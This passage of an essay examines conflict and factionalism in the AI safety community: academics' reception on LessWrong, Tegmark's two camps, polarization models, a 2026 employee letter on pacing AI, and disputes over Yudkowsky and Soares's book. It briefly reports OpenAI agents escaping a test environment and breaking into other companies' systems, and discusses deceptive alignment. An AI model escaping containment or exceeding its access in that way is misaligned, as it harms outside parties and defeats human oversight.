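Hadfield-Menell said he had stayed off LessWrong because he expected a bad reception. He gave the example of a Yudkowsky comment beginning "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise" on one of Jan Kulveit's posts. Kulveit agreed that the comment was arrogant and failed to consider what would follow if his post's main assumption were true. Habryka disliked the tone but thought the comment made a relevant point. The comment had a very low score on the Alignment Forum before the argument drew attention to it, so experienced users had apparently voted against it. Kulveit still posts on LessWrong.

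Hadfield-Menell didn't leave alignment either. He went on to supervise and collaborate with people from the community, and had recently run a peer-reviewed alignment track. He described a smaller loss, saying he cited LessWrong less and was wary of sending students there.

Hadfield-Menell's other example would be more serious, if his account is accurate. He said that in the field's early days an economist published a paper arguing that alignment would have a certain property if certain assumptions held, and then posted about it on LessWrong. Commenters kept telling the economist that the assumptions were false, and nobody discussed what followed from the assumptions. The economist asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody else could read the comments.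 Habryka suspected that the story left something out because, in his experience as a moderator, an aggrieved person's summary is seldom fair to both sides.

Michael Cohen designed an agent that he could prove would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome, and he found that almost nobody on LessWrong was interested. He suspected that people didn't want a reason to be more hopeful, though he said nobody had been rude to him. Habryka thought the reason was simply that Cohen's paper was very dense, and offered to try to write a more approachable presentation. Esben Kran said others had told him of mathematicians who tried to engage with one of the community's theories and were dumbfounded by its lack of rigour.

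Andrew Critch, who had also spent years correcting misreadings of CIRL, said that people who post on LessWrong need a thick skin. If they write that something would help, others will reply that it wouldn't be enough. He advised them to start by saying that their proposal will not save the world. He thought the site had improved since GPT-4, partly because readers could now vote separately on whether they agreed with a comment and whether it was good. Hadfield-Menell hoped this would continue. He said he had complained because he thought the site was worth improving, and that he'd had many good conversations with people from it.

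### Shah's reasons for posting less

Years earlier, while working at Russell's centre, Shah had listed what discouraged him from taking part in LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. First, most of the audience shared assumptions that he did not. He called these assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint", then "viewpoint X" because the first name wasn't quite accurate. People who held this viewpoint concentrated on extremely intelligent systems and described them in terms of utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome. They wanted each idea to connect, step by step, to a full solution. They also preferred exactness to methods that could tolerate some error.

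Shah saw the effect in the voting, the posts and the replies. He wrote the first two chapters of a series to lead readers towards his actual view in the third, but the third got fewer votes than most of the earlier material. He thought that all of the latest twenty or so posts on the Alignment Forum, excluding newsletters and one retrospective, came from viewpoint X.

Shah found some of viewpoint X reasonable in moderation, but said he was put off by the lack of people who thought more as he did. He expected that a critical comment from someone with viewpoint X would probably not be useful to him, but that he would feel obliged to answer it. Writing comments was also slow. When he and Alex Turner once moved a discussion to private messages, they reached an understanding about five times faster. Shah never complained of rudeness, and he intended to keep posting. He thought the mismatch in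 viewpoints probably deterred other safety researchers with a machine learning background much more, some of whom had deliberately chosen not to engage with viewpoint X.

Polite commenters wouldn't have solved Shah's problem, because a forum can lose people simply when nearly everyone there is interested in something else. Each departure makes the remaining audience more uniform.

The moderators did sometimes act against contemptuous comments. When a commenter on the Alignment Forum suggested that people who argued by analogy in a certain way might be too stupid to build anything dangerous, the moderators removed the comment from the Forum and left it visible only on LessWrong. One participant explained that many safety agendas look fundamentally mistaken to people working on the others, so researchers sharing the Forum would have to stop sniping and argue about the foundations at proper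 length.

### Universities had their own reasons

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article, describes a field that built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish, and lost some outside scrutiny as a result. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger had also written on LessWrong that some established researchers placed its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and are very confident. He connected this with claims that LessWrong users had endorsed without much support, such as the claim that AIs will be rational agents.

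These academics were put off by what the community believed and how sure its members seemed. None of the remarks is about how safety researchers treated each other or academics. Many academics may never have encountered either. One person who went to academic AI conferences told LessWrong readers that nobody there mentioned Yudkowsky or MIRI, even to attack them.

Safety researchers had practical reasons for keeping to themselves. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. According to Transformer, many also thought peer review was too slow for a field where three months is a long time. Academics who wanted to study the most advanced models often felt they had to join a company. Transformer still attributes part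 of the distance to insularity. It reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignored the existing literature and reinvented its methods, and notes that working on alignment professionally does not guarantee admission to the Alignment Forum. Transformer discloses that its main funder also pays for much of the work the article describes.

Some of the rejection came first from academics. Habryka called trying to publish on existential risk in academic venues "absolute hell", especially before 2022. Hadfield-Menell said that machine learning researchers had also engaged with CIRL superficially, because he had cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom and taken Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. A safety researcher described the field's habits as something like a trauma response to scientists ignoring it for twenty years. He also said he hadn't really understood how research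 worked until he attended a machine learning conference, and that preparing work for publication often improved it.

Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. LessWrong may have become somewhat more welcoming over the same period, but judging by Hadfield-Menell and Habryka's argument, it hadn't changed drastically. ChatGPT is a better explanation for the rise in interest, because it made powerful AI seem much less far-fetched. So academics' doubts about the subject were probably a bigger obstacle than rudeness.

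### Contempt for LessWrong

Academics and company researchers have been just as rude about LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell called some of the community's beliefs "pseudo-religious", and said its members had misread a mathematical framework in a way that would disappoint him from an advanced undergraduate.

Turner is harder to classify because he made his name on LessWrong and now works as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he says he is part of the Scalable Alignment team. He took part in *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a written dialogue held at the very end of 2023 and published about a year later. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well in training because it is secretly planning to pursue other goals. Turner thought only flimsy arguments supported the idea that language models would develop such a hidden planner just by learning to predict text,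 and he said the LessWrong community had "largely written fanfiction alignment research".

One reader was very glad to see the dialogue published but objected to the insult, arguing that Turner could have made the same point by saying the community had been working from bad assumptions. The reader also accused him of attributing predictions to people who hadn't made them, and said most of those people had worried about a different danger, systems that developers deliberately train to achieve results. Another reader answered with a recent passage by the writer Scott Alexander that did seem to express the worry Turner was attacking. Turner's partner in the dialogue wouldn't have accused anyone of writing fan fiction, but saw some value in rudely shaking people out of lazy habits.

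The first reader was sad that Turner had largely stopped taking part in LessWrong, where his posts were about as popular as Soares's. Turner disliked the community's manners because a conversation with Soares had spoiled his enthusiasm for theory. But a researcher who had spent years on deceptive alignment would have learned little from Turner's remark except that a former colleague despised the work. Pessimist critics often tell the people they criticise just as little.

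### What AI experts know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10 per cent answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent (about ten people) were safety researchers.

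Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms. The table shows the share who had at most heard of each one, omitting two basic machine learning terms that nearly everyone knew.

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| The AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
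| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The last two terms come from machine learning, and over 40 per cent of respondents didn't know them either, so some of the gap is just because specialists often don't know another field's vocabulary.

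Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group generally knew less about safety research. For example, 41 per cent of respondents less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off, against 15 per cent of those who knew the term fairly well.

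In Field's survey, respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation), and some of it may come from the ten safety researchers, who both knew the safety terms and worried a great deal. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the survey can't establish this, since people who think the risk is overstated have less reason to read about it.

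The survey also included a small experiment, in which Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI. When Field asked for respondents' opinions again, they had hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because each person read only one short text and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

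Field didn't ask whether respondents had read LessWrong, met a safety researcher, or seen anyone criticised. Someone who has never heard of scalable oversight may have been put off before learning about it, or may just work on something else. Most of the experts surveyed weren't hostile to the subject. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, people interested in safety were probably more likely to answer, and anyone the community had repelled could easily have ignored the email.

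### How to tell the explanations apart

If academics stay away from the forums because posts there don't count towards a job or promotion, they should be willing to do safety research when they can publish it somewhere that does count. Organisers of peer-reviewed alignment tracks could check this by counting how many authors have a record in machine learning but have never posted on LessWrong, and asking them why they submitted.

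Vael Gates's interviews with about a hundred AI researchers suggest that they prefer technical material by people from their own field. Someone could test the effect of vocabulary by giving machine learning researchers the same result in two versions, one written for LessWrong and one for a conference, and asking whether they would build on it. A third version could leave out any mention of extinction. If readers liked that one much better, the subject was putting them off more than the language.

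The effect of harsh comments is harder to isolate, because weak posts probably attract more of them. But LessWrong's posts are public, so researchers could collect first posts by people with academic jobs and ask readers who hadn't seen the replies to rate their quality. They could then compare what the writers of similarly rated posts did next after harsh replies and after civil ones. The comparison should include later work published anywhere, because an academic who never returned to LessWrong but kept publishing on safety, as Hadfield-Menell did, is a loss mainly to the site. If many gave up the subject after one bad reception, as the economist reportedly did, the field has lost people it had already interested.

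## How disagreement hardens into camps

Hadfield-Menell cites LessWrong less than he used to but still works with people from it, so his quarrel with the community hasn't put him in a faction. Factions form when people use someone's position in a disagreement to decide whether to believe their results, hire them or invite them. Each of these habits makes the disagreement harder to end. Researchers who discount the other side's results can't learn from those results that they were wrong. Those who hire only people who agree with them seldom meet a good opponent at work, and those who socialise only with their own side hear the opposing case mainly from people who reject it.

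Some separation is harmless. An interpretability team that hires only experimenters may respect theorists but not need one. It would be acting like a faction if it turned away a good experimenter because of their opinion of AI companies.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable because of competition, weak regulation or China. Its members conclude that their own company or country should build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because the result might be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding standards like those a drug must meet before it goes on sale.

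Tegmark based the division partly on two public statements. In 2023, people from both camps, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, released a more specific statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people signed. Tegmark personally offered the statement to the chief executive of every leading American AI company, and none signed.

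People can refuse to sign the statement without wanting to race. An OpenAI employee said it was too vague to be a good basis for law, and that a ban would probably push development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. The employee also told colleagues that they could sign without fear and offered to talk to anyone who was worried. Another reader, who had signed the 2023 warning, liked the statement's demand for scientific consensus but not its demand for public support, because the public had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. Tegmark also knew of someone at a top company who agreed with the statement but feared that signing would damage their career.

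Tegmark's division also doesn't match the one between pessimist critics and prosaic researchers. Soares and Wentworth had asked whether their colleagues' research dealt with the hard part of alignment, while Tegmark asked whether anyone should be racing. Someone can run experiments on language models and also want a ban. One commenter once hoped to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave that up after realising how hard it would be to align. They now supported the campaign to stop the race but expected it to fail, so they still thought about alignment, mainly to keep Camp A from killing everyone.

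### Does naming the camps make them worse?

Raemon, who took part in the written conversation about Kwa's year at MIRI, thought Tegmark had found a real difference but worried about "reifying the groups more into existence". People who have to say which side they are on may start to defend it. Raemon also pointed out that Camp B includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who would accept it once it was safe. Others answered that these two groups want the same thing for now, and that the campaign organisations PauseAI and Stop AI, which differ on this point, are allies in practice.

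A second objection came from a participant in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, who accepted that encouraging factions is sometimes right but thought it bad form on LessWrong, where people are supposed to hold beliefs without making them part of their identity. Another participant was annoyed that Tegmark's scheme had no room for their position. They wanted governments to try hard for global coordination, and they wanted more safety work in case that failed, but they didn't think a relatively responsible company should stop on its own.

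Tegmark's defenders thought vagueness was the greater danger. One said the name "AI safety" had covered both people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it, and that the post ended a false alliance. On this view, if one plan will kill everyone and the other won't, making the difference clear matters more than politeness. The commenter didn't think members of Camp A were immoral for their views, but thought people sometimes have to shame others to get what they want.

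*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, written by a pessimist about alignment, agreed with much of Camp B but called the division into camps counterproductive. It preferred to distinguish two plans: stopping the race through international agreement, and trying to make superintelligence go well if the race continues. Someone can work on one plan and be glad that others are working on the other. It suggested that stopping the race had far less funding, so extra money might do more good there, even in the view of people who had more hope for safety research.

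In the writer's account, some people work on safety during the race because they sincerely think it is the best they can do, while others mainly want status and have persuaded themselves that their own company must win. The two groups often belong to the same communities, and the sincere people pick up some of the status-seekers' reluctance to support a halt. Camps might then form if everyone is asked which side they are on, because the question could push the sincere people closer to the status-seekers and further from the pessimists. Somebody in the discussion objected that the plans do conflict to some extent, because people who have given up on stopping the race and trust their own alignment work have a reason to go faster.

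### Whether opponents mean what they say

The most bitter part of the discussion under Tegmark's post was about sincerity. Someone proposed a third group, of people who were unsure which plan would work and wanted both to have enough resources. Another commenter called this group "fake", because almost everyone who claimed that view was really supporting the race. The commenter compared Camp A to a cake that is 90 per cent poison, which nobody would eat for the sake of the rest, and argued that it made sense to judge its members as one because they directed money, hiring and even parties more or less as a unit. An opponent answered that if twelve of the twenty people in a composite photograph are fake, it still shows eight real people.

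The claim about funding and hiring can be checked, and it may be true. But someone who treats every moderate statement as a cover for racing loses a main way of finding out what colleagues believe, because a researcher who really is unsure would say the same things as one who is hiding support for racing.

A similar argument took place under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*. One participant had explained the case for pessimism step by step to several people, and some followed all of it but still weren't convinced. They doubted, for example, that rapid self-improvement was likely, or thought that developers could keep a system correctable by not making it too capable. Some thought an AI would only need to be very slightly kind to leave people the solar system. The participant thought such people could be biased on other matters and still be right that this doubt wasn't an excuse. The opposing view was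 that anyone who says safe AGI is achievable should defend that claim in public against serious technical criticism, and that "I don't share your intuition" is no defence. It is fair to demand this of an expert whose advice others act on, but failing to do it doesn't prove that the expert is insincere.

### Company staff and their critics

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes two networks within AI safety, one that developed around Yudkowsky and LessWrong and another that developed around effective altruism and the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Someone who works for an AI company may have low standing in one circle and high standing in another.

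When LessWrong users discussed Ngo's history of the field in 2026, several were wary of anyone going to work for the AI companies. One imagined an average MATS fellow asking whether to take a governance job at OpenAI, and thought "oh god definitely no", because most fellows wouldn't notice the job changing them. Another compared such jobs to joining an evil empire in the hope of leaking its invasion plans, and said most people who try this end up helping the empire. A third had trained himself to treat any pull towards mainstream status as a trap.

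That third remark makes sense only if status elsewhere lies with the companies. The complaint about a camp that directs hiring and parties also suggests that it does, as does a complaint in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* about people who enjoy funding, social prestige and influence over regulators without having earned them as experts. All of this comes from people who dislike the companies' influence and write about it at length, so it is better evidence of resentment than of how often anyone refuses to hire or meet someone from the other side. Some people are still willing to talk to those they disagree with. Marks and Ngo agreed to talk in person after their long public argument, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* invited more hopeful researchers to spend several hours comparing views.

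### A model of mistrust

Camps can form without any dishonesty or ill will. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) describe a computer model of scientists who all want the truth and share all their data but still end up permanently divided.

Each scientist chooses between an old method that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new method is better, but nobody knows this. Everyone starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is better. In each round, those above 0.5 try the new method and report the results, while those at or below 0.5 stay with the old one and learn nothing new from it. Then everyone updates their belief.

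If they trusted each other completely, they would always end up agreeing, usually on the better method. O'Connor and Weatherall instead have them doubt reports from people whose beliefs differ from their own. Suppose Ian reports a result to Jill. Her new belief is an average of what she would think if the result were real and what she would think if it weren't, weighted by how far she trusts the report:

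new belief = (belief if the result is real × trust) + (belief if it isn't × (1 − trust))

Her trust depends on three numbers. The gap between her belief and Ian's is *d*, the strength of her mistrust is *m*, and the probability she gave the result before hearing of it is *p*:

trust = 1 − (*d* × *m*, or 1 if that is smaller) × (1 − *p*)

If they agree, *d* is zero and she believes him completely. Once *d* × *m* reaches 1, her trust has fallen to *p*, the probability she started with, so his report has no effect on her.

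Suppose the new method works either 70 or 30 per cent of the time. Ian's belief that it is the better method starts at 0.6 and Jill's at 0.3, and *m* is 2. Ian tries it once and succeeds. Jill had given a success a probability of 0.42. With full trust she would move to 0.5, and if she were sure the success hadn't happened she would fall to about 0.16. Her trust is 0.65, so she ends up at 0.38. Ian, who trusts himself, rises to 0.78. The same calculation for two more successes gives the following:

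| Successes reported | Ian | Jill | Jill, if she trusted Ian fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Each success has made Jill more confident in the new method, but Ian's confidence has risen faster. After the third, the gap between them is just over 0.5, and she starts to ignore him. Her own confidence is still below 0.5, so she won't try the method herself. She would start listening to Ian again only if a run of failures brought his confidence back towards hers.

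O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model a thousand times for each combination of settings. Overall, half the runs ended in a lasting division, 40 per cent in agreement on the better method and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because the figures depend on the settings. A lasting division is possible only if *m* is above 1, so that some people ignore others entirely. When *m* is exactly 1, the group always agrees in the end but takes two or three times as long as it would with full trust. Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher who programmed his own version, explains that larger groups divide more often because they are more likely to include a few strong sceptics from the start.

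If the model holds for AI safety, people in the field can be quite suspicious of each other's work without lasting harm, provided they don't stop listening altogether. Some clearly still listen. Habryka changed his mind about part of the CIRL work after days of argument, and Ngo revised a history he had written when commenters corrected him.

In a later model by the same two philosophers, each person considers several unrelated questions. As *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* explains, people who distrust those who disagree with them form factions whose members agree on all the questions, even though everyone reports honestly. This may be why opinions on how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve and whether companies can be trusted so often go together, although some of these questions are logically connected.

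Several of the model's assumptions fail in AI safety. The simulated scientists can test the new method repeatedly, and they agree on what counts as success, while AI safety researchers don't. Soares could believe every number in a prosaic researcher's paper and still think the results irrelevant to a much more capable system, so more trust wouldn't bring the two together. The model also assumes that everyone reports what they find, but Ngo argues that people at the companies kept quiet about their doubts. And the simulated scientists judge each other only by their beliefs, while real researchers also know each other's employers and past mistakes.

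Weisberg also found that, in the model, a scientist who hears two colleagues with different views may be moved so far by the first that he ignores the second, so his final belief depends on whom he heard first. Weisberg says any model of this kind has the same flaw. Although it is a flaw in reasoning, people may well reason this way. A newcomer who encounters LessWrong before an AI company's safety team could end up with different views from one who encounters them in the opposite order.

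### Why slow agreement can be useful

A field can also agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and for decades scientists pursued both this idea and the theory that excess acid was to blame. In 1954 a respected specialist examined tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers reasonably believed him and dropped the idea for about twenty years. A Greek doctor who went on treating ulcers with antibiotics, apparently with success, was fined. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually showed that bacteria were the main cause and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

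In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. They use whichever looks better, and update on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Suppose ten researchers are comparing a method that works 50 per cent of the time with one that works 55 per cent, and the first trials of the better method go badly. If all ten hear about these trials at once, they may all give the method up, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. If three of them don't hear about the trials, or are too stubborn to change their minds, they keep using the method. With enough trials its advantage becomes clear, and they can persuade the others to return to it.

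The community does better if some people keep working on the unpopular option for a while, either because they have less contact with the rest or because they start with strong opinions. But if scientists have both little contact and extreme opinions, they may never agree, and many of them continue with the worse method. Zollman concludes that diversity is valuable only if it is temporary. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

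This gives some support to the pessimist critics' stubbornness. Agent foundations had eight people left in 2025, and a few disappointing years at MIRI could easily have led the field to abandon theory. Wentworth's proposal for a mostly separate community of physicists would protect theory by limiting contact, as Zollman describes. But those physicists would also have, or soon form, strong opinions about everyone else's work, and Zollman found that separation and strong opinions together prevent agreement.

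AI safety differs from Zollman's model in three ways. Zollman's scientists have as long as they need, and nobody suffers if they spend years on the worse method. AI safety researchers may have only a few years, and some critics think that prosaic research is doing damage. The methods in the model are also rivals, whereas theorists and experimenters in AI safety could make each other's work more useful.

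In Zollman's healthy case, people resist weak evidence but change their minds when the evidence is strong. This has happened in AI safety at least twice. MIRI gave up its own research programme when it didn't work, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its favourite tool when a simpler one did better. In both cases the evidence came from the group's own work, so it is unclear whether either group would have believed the same result from an opponent.

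### The letter of July 2026

People at the AI companies have asked for help in slowing AI down, so AI safety has not split permanently along Tegmark's line. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. By early August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since started his own company.

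Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are low, but the signatories include many of the most senior people. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. Several researchers whose field or work the pessimist critics had attacked also signed, including Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, which has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Some people evidently still didn't want their names on such a statement, though fear of an employer is only one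 possible reason.

The signers disagree among themselves, and the text they signed calls for no pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes. The comments Mowshowitz collected show how their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. A fourth, Dean Ball, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. By Tegmark's definitions, people close to both camps work at the same company and signed the same text.

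The 2025 statement called for a prohibition, while the 2026 signers asked only for the means to slow down later. Someone could support that and keep racing in the meantime, as the companies were doing, so the request doesn't mean Camp A had come over to Camp B. Mowshowitz thought the narrower request was deliberate and wise, because an explicit call to stop would have lost many signatures.

Soares, who could not have signed because he doesn't work for an AI company, went through the statement clause by clause, as he had with his colleagues' plans in 2022. He approved of the warning that AI development might accelerate beyond human control. But he objected strongly to the opening, which says that a better future is "not guaranteed", and compared it to engineers promoting a bridge when experts disagree about whether its chance of collapse is 2 per cent or 90 per cent. He wanted the signers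 to say that society might need to stop before automated AI research got out of control. Still, he called the statement progress and thanked its organisers. Mowshowitz also thought the wording was weak, but disagreed with Soares about how much that mattered.

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, became more optimistic, largely because of the letter. He had published rough probabilities for several possible futures, and he now raised his estimates for the ones in which people act more cautiously. Mowshowitz directed readers looking for possible next steps to research from MIRI and to work on loss of control by Peter Barnett, who in 2023 had been wondering whether to give up technical research. If governments take up the request, company staff and pessimist critics would have practical work to do together.

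Events probably did more to produce this than argument between the camps did. A week before the statement came out, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said the world might have to pace AI development. A statement with supporters at so many rival companies must have taken longer than a week to prepare, but the breach gave employees a new reason to sign.

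Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave endorsements, but neither endorsement included a promise to slow down. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help build the means to do so. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Mowshowitz, who quotes both endorsements, noticed that the AI company xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatures.

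## What disputes do to the field's credibility

Politicians, donors and voters will decide much of what happens with AI, but few of them can judge a technical argument about alignment, so they have to choose whom to believe. When safety researchers contradict each other in public, an outsider might think that nobody in the field knows anything, or might be reassured that its members are willing to argue.

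At least one group of sceptics has used the disagreement against the field. Critics of Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate work throughout the economy, say it will help to destroy the world. Its three founders replied in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who worked at MIRI.) They wrote that they wanted to engage with these critics but had "no standard argument to respond to", since no single text unites the AI safety community. They did see Yudkowsky as a central figure in the community, so they took *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Soares had published that September, as the nearest thing to a standard case.

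### One book stands in for a field

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They want an international halt.

Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could also doubt the motives of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

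They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so the founders expect developers to get something much closer to what they train for. They also doubt that humanity has only one try, because they expect AI to pass through a stage when, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and people can notice and correct its faults. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Some of that improvement came from RLHF, so the founders were using a success of prosaic safety research as evidence against that research's pessimist critics. They wrote this eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

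When the essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that developers adjust a model's parameters only through a simple scoring rule, which they choose largely by guesswork, so their control is less fine than it sounds. Another said that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. The second reader found the general argument for doom fairly convincing but the version in the book under review weak, and thought critics should look for the best version across several texts, as academics normally do. Someone else answered that a reviewer could reasonably rely on the latest and most careful statement by the people being reviewed, but agreed that refuting the book would not refute the whole community.

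When a field has no agreed statement, its opponents can choose who represents it, and they have good reason to choose whoever makes the most extreme claim to the largest audience. Prosaic researchers who had spent years disagreeing with Yudkowsky found him treated as their representative. The disagreement gave the founders an opening, but they were defending their own company and would surely have written a reply to a united field as well.

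Contempt also seems to have shaped the exchange. One forum reader, who respected people on both sides, saw animosity in the essay and thought some of the attacks on its writers on LessWrong had gone too far. The reader found it hard to learn much from either. Another reader blamed Yudkowsky and Soares for the anger, citing Yudkowsky's remark that people who expect AGI to take more than thirty years are no "smarter than a potted plant".

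### Many arguments for one conclusion

When people reach the same conclusion for different reasons, they can look as if they started with the conclusion and then went looking for arguments. Economists mostly give one reason for disliking tariffs, but safety researchers give different reasons for thinking AI is dangerous. One fears that language models will learn to scheme, while another thinks the real danger lies in systems nobody has built yet.

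The usual reply is that people can disagree about how something will happen and still be right that it will. Researchers who expected human-level AI once disagreed about whether it would come from systems that learned to play games, a program that rewrote itself, or larger neural networks. Most were wrong about the route, but the growth in computing power they were all counting on did matter. Economists also have far more data about tariffs than anyone has about superintelligence. And the optimists don't share a standard argument either. Some think alignment is easy, while others think it is hard but that people will be able to control a misaligned system.

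How well this reply works depends on what the disagreement is about. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one is about 27 per cent, and each new danger that researchers identify raises the total. But researchers also argue that some of the dangers their colleagues propose are imaginary. An outsider who accepted all these objections might cut each figure to 2 per cent, which would lower the total to about 6 per cent.

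Someone who believes Turner's objection to the arguments for deceptive alignment should worry less. Soares's review of his colleagues' plans has the opposite effect, because if he is right that the plans don't work, the danger is greater than it looked. Much of the pessimists' internal criticism is like his, so it strengthens the case for concern, even if a casual reader notices only that the experts are quarrelling.

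### What reviewers inside the community wrote

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought these disputes to a general audience. The best-known reviews from inside the community were by writers and a philosopher, though technical researchers joined the arguments that followed.

Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk, says she seriously worries about superintelligence. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she notes that most safety researchers, like Shah, expect work on present systems to carry over to later ones. She thinks the book's certainty depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, yet the book gives this jump two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky had told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments don't need the jump, but she still thought they did.

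She also noticed that his conclusions hadn't changed since 2008. Back then he imagined programmers writing an AI by hand, but the book is about neural networks that nobody designs in detail. She called its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The founders of Mechanize made much the same complaint two months later. They may well have reached it independently, but anyone who read both saw a worried insider and a commercial opponent agree.

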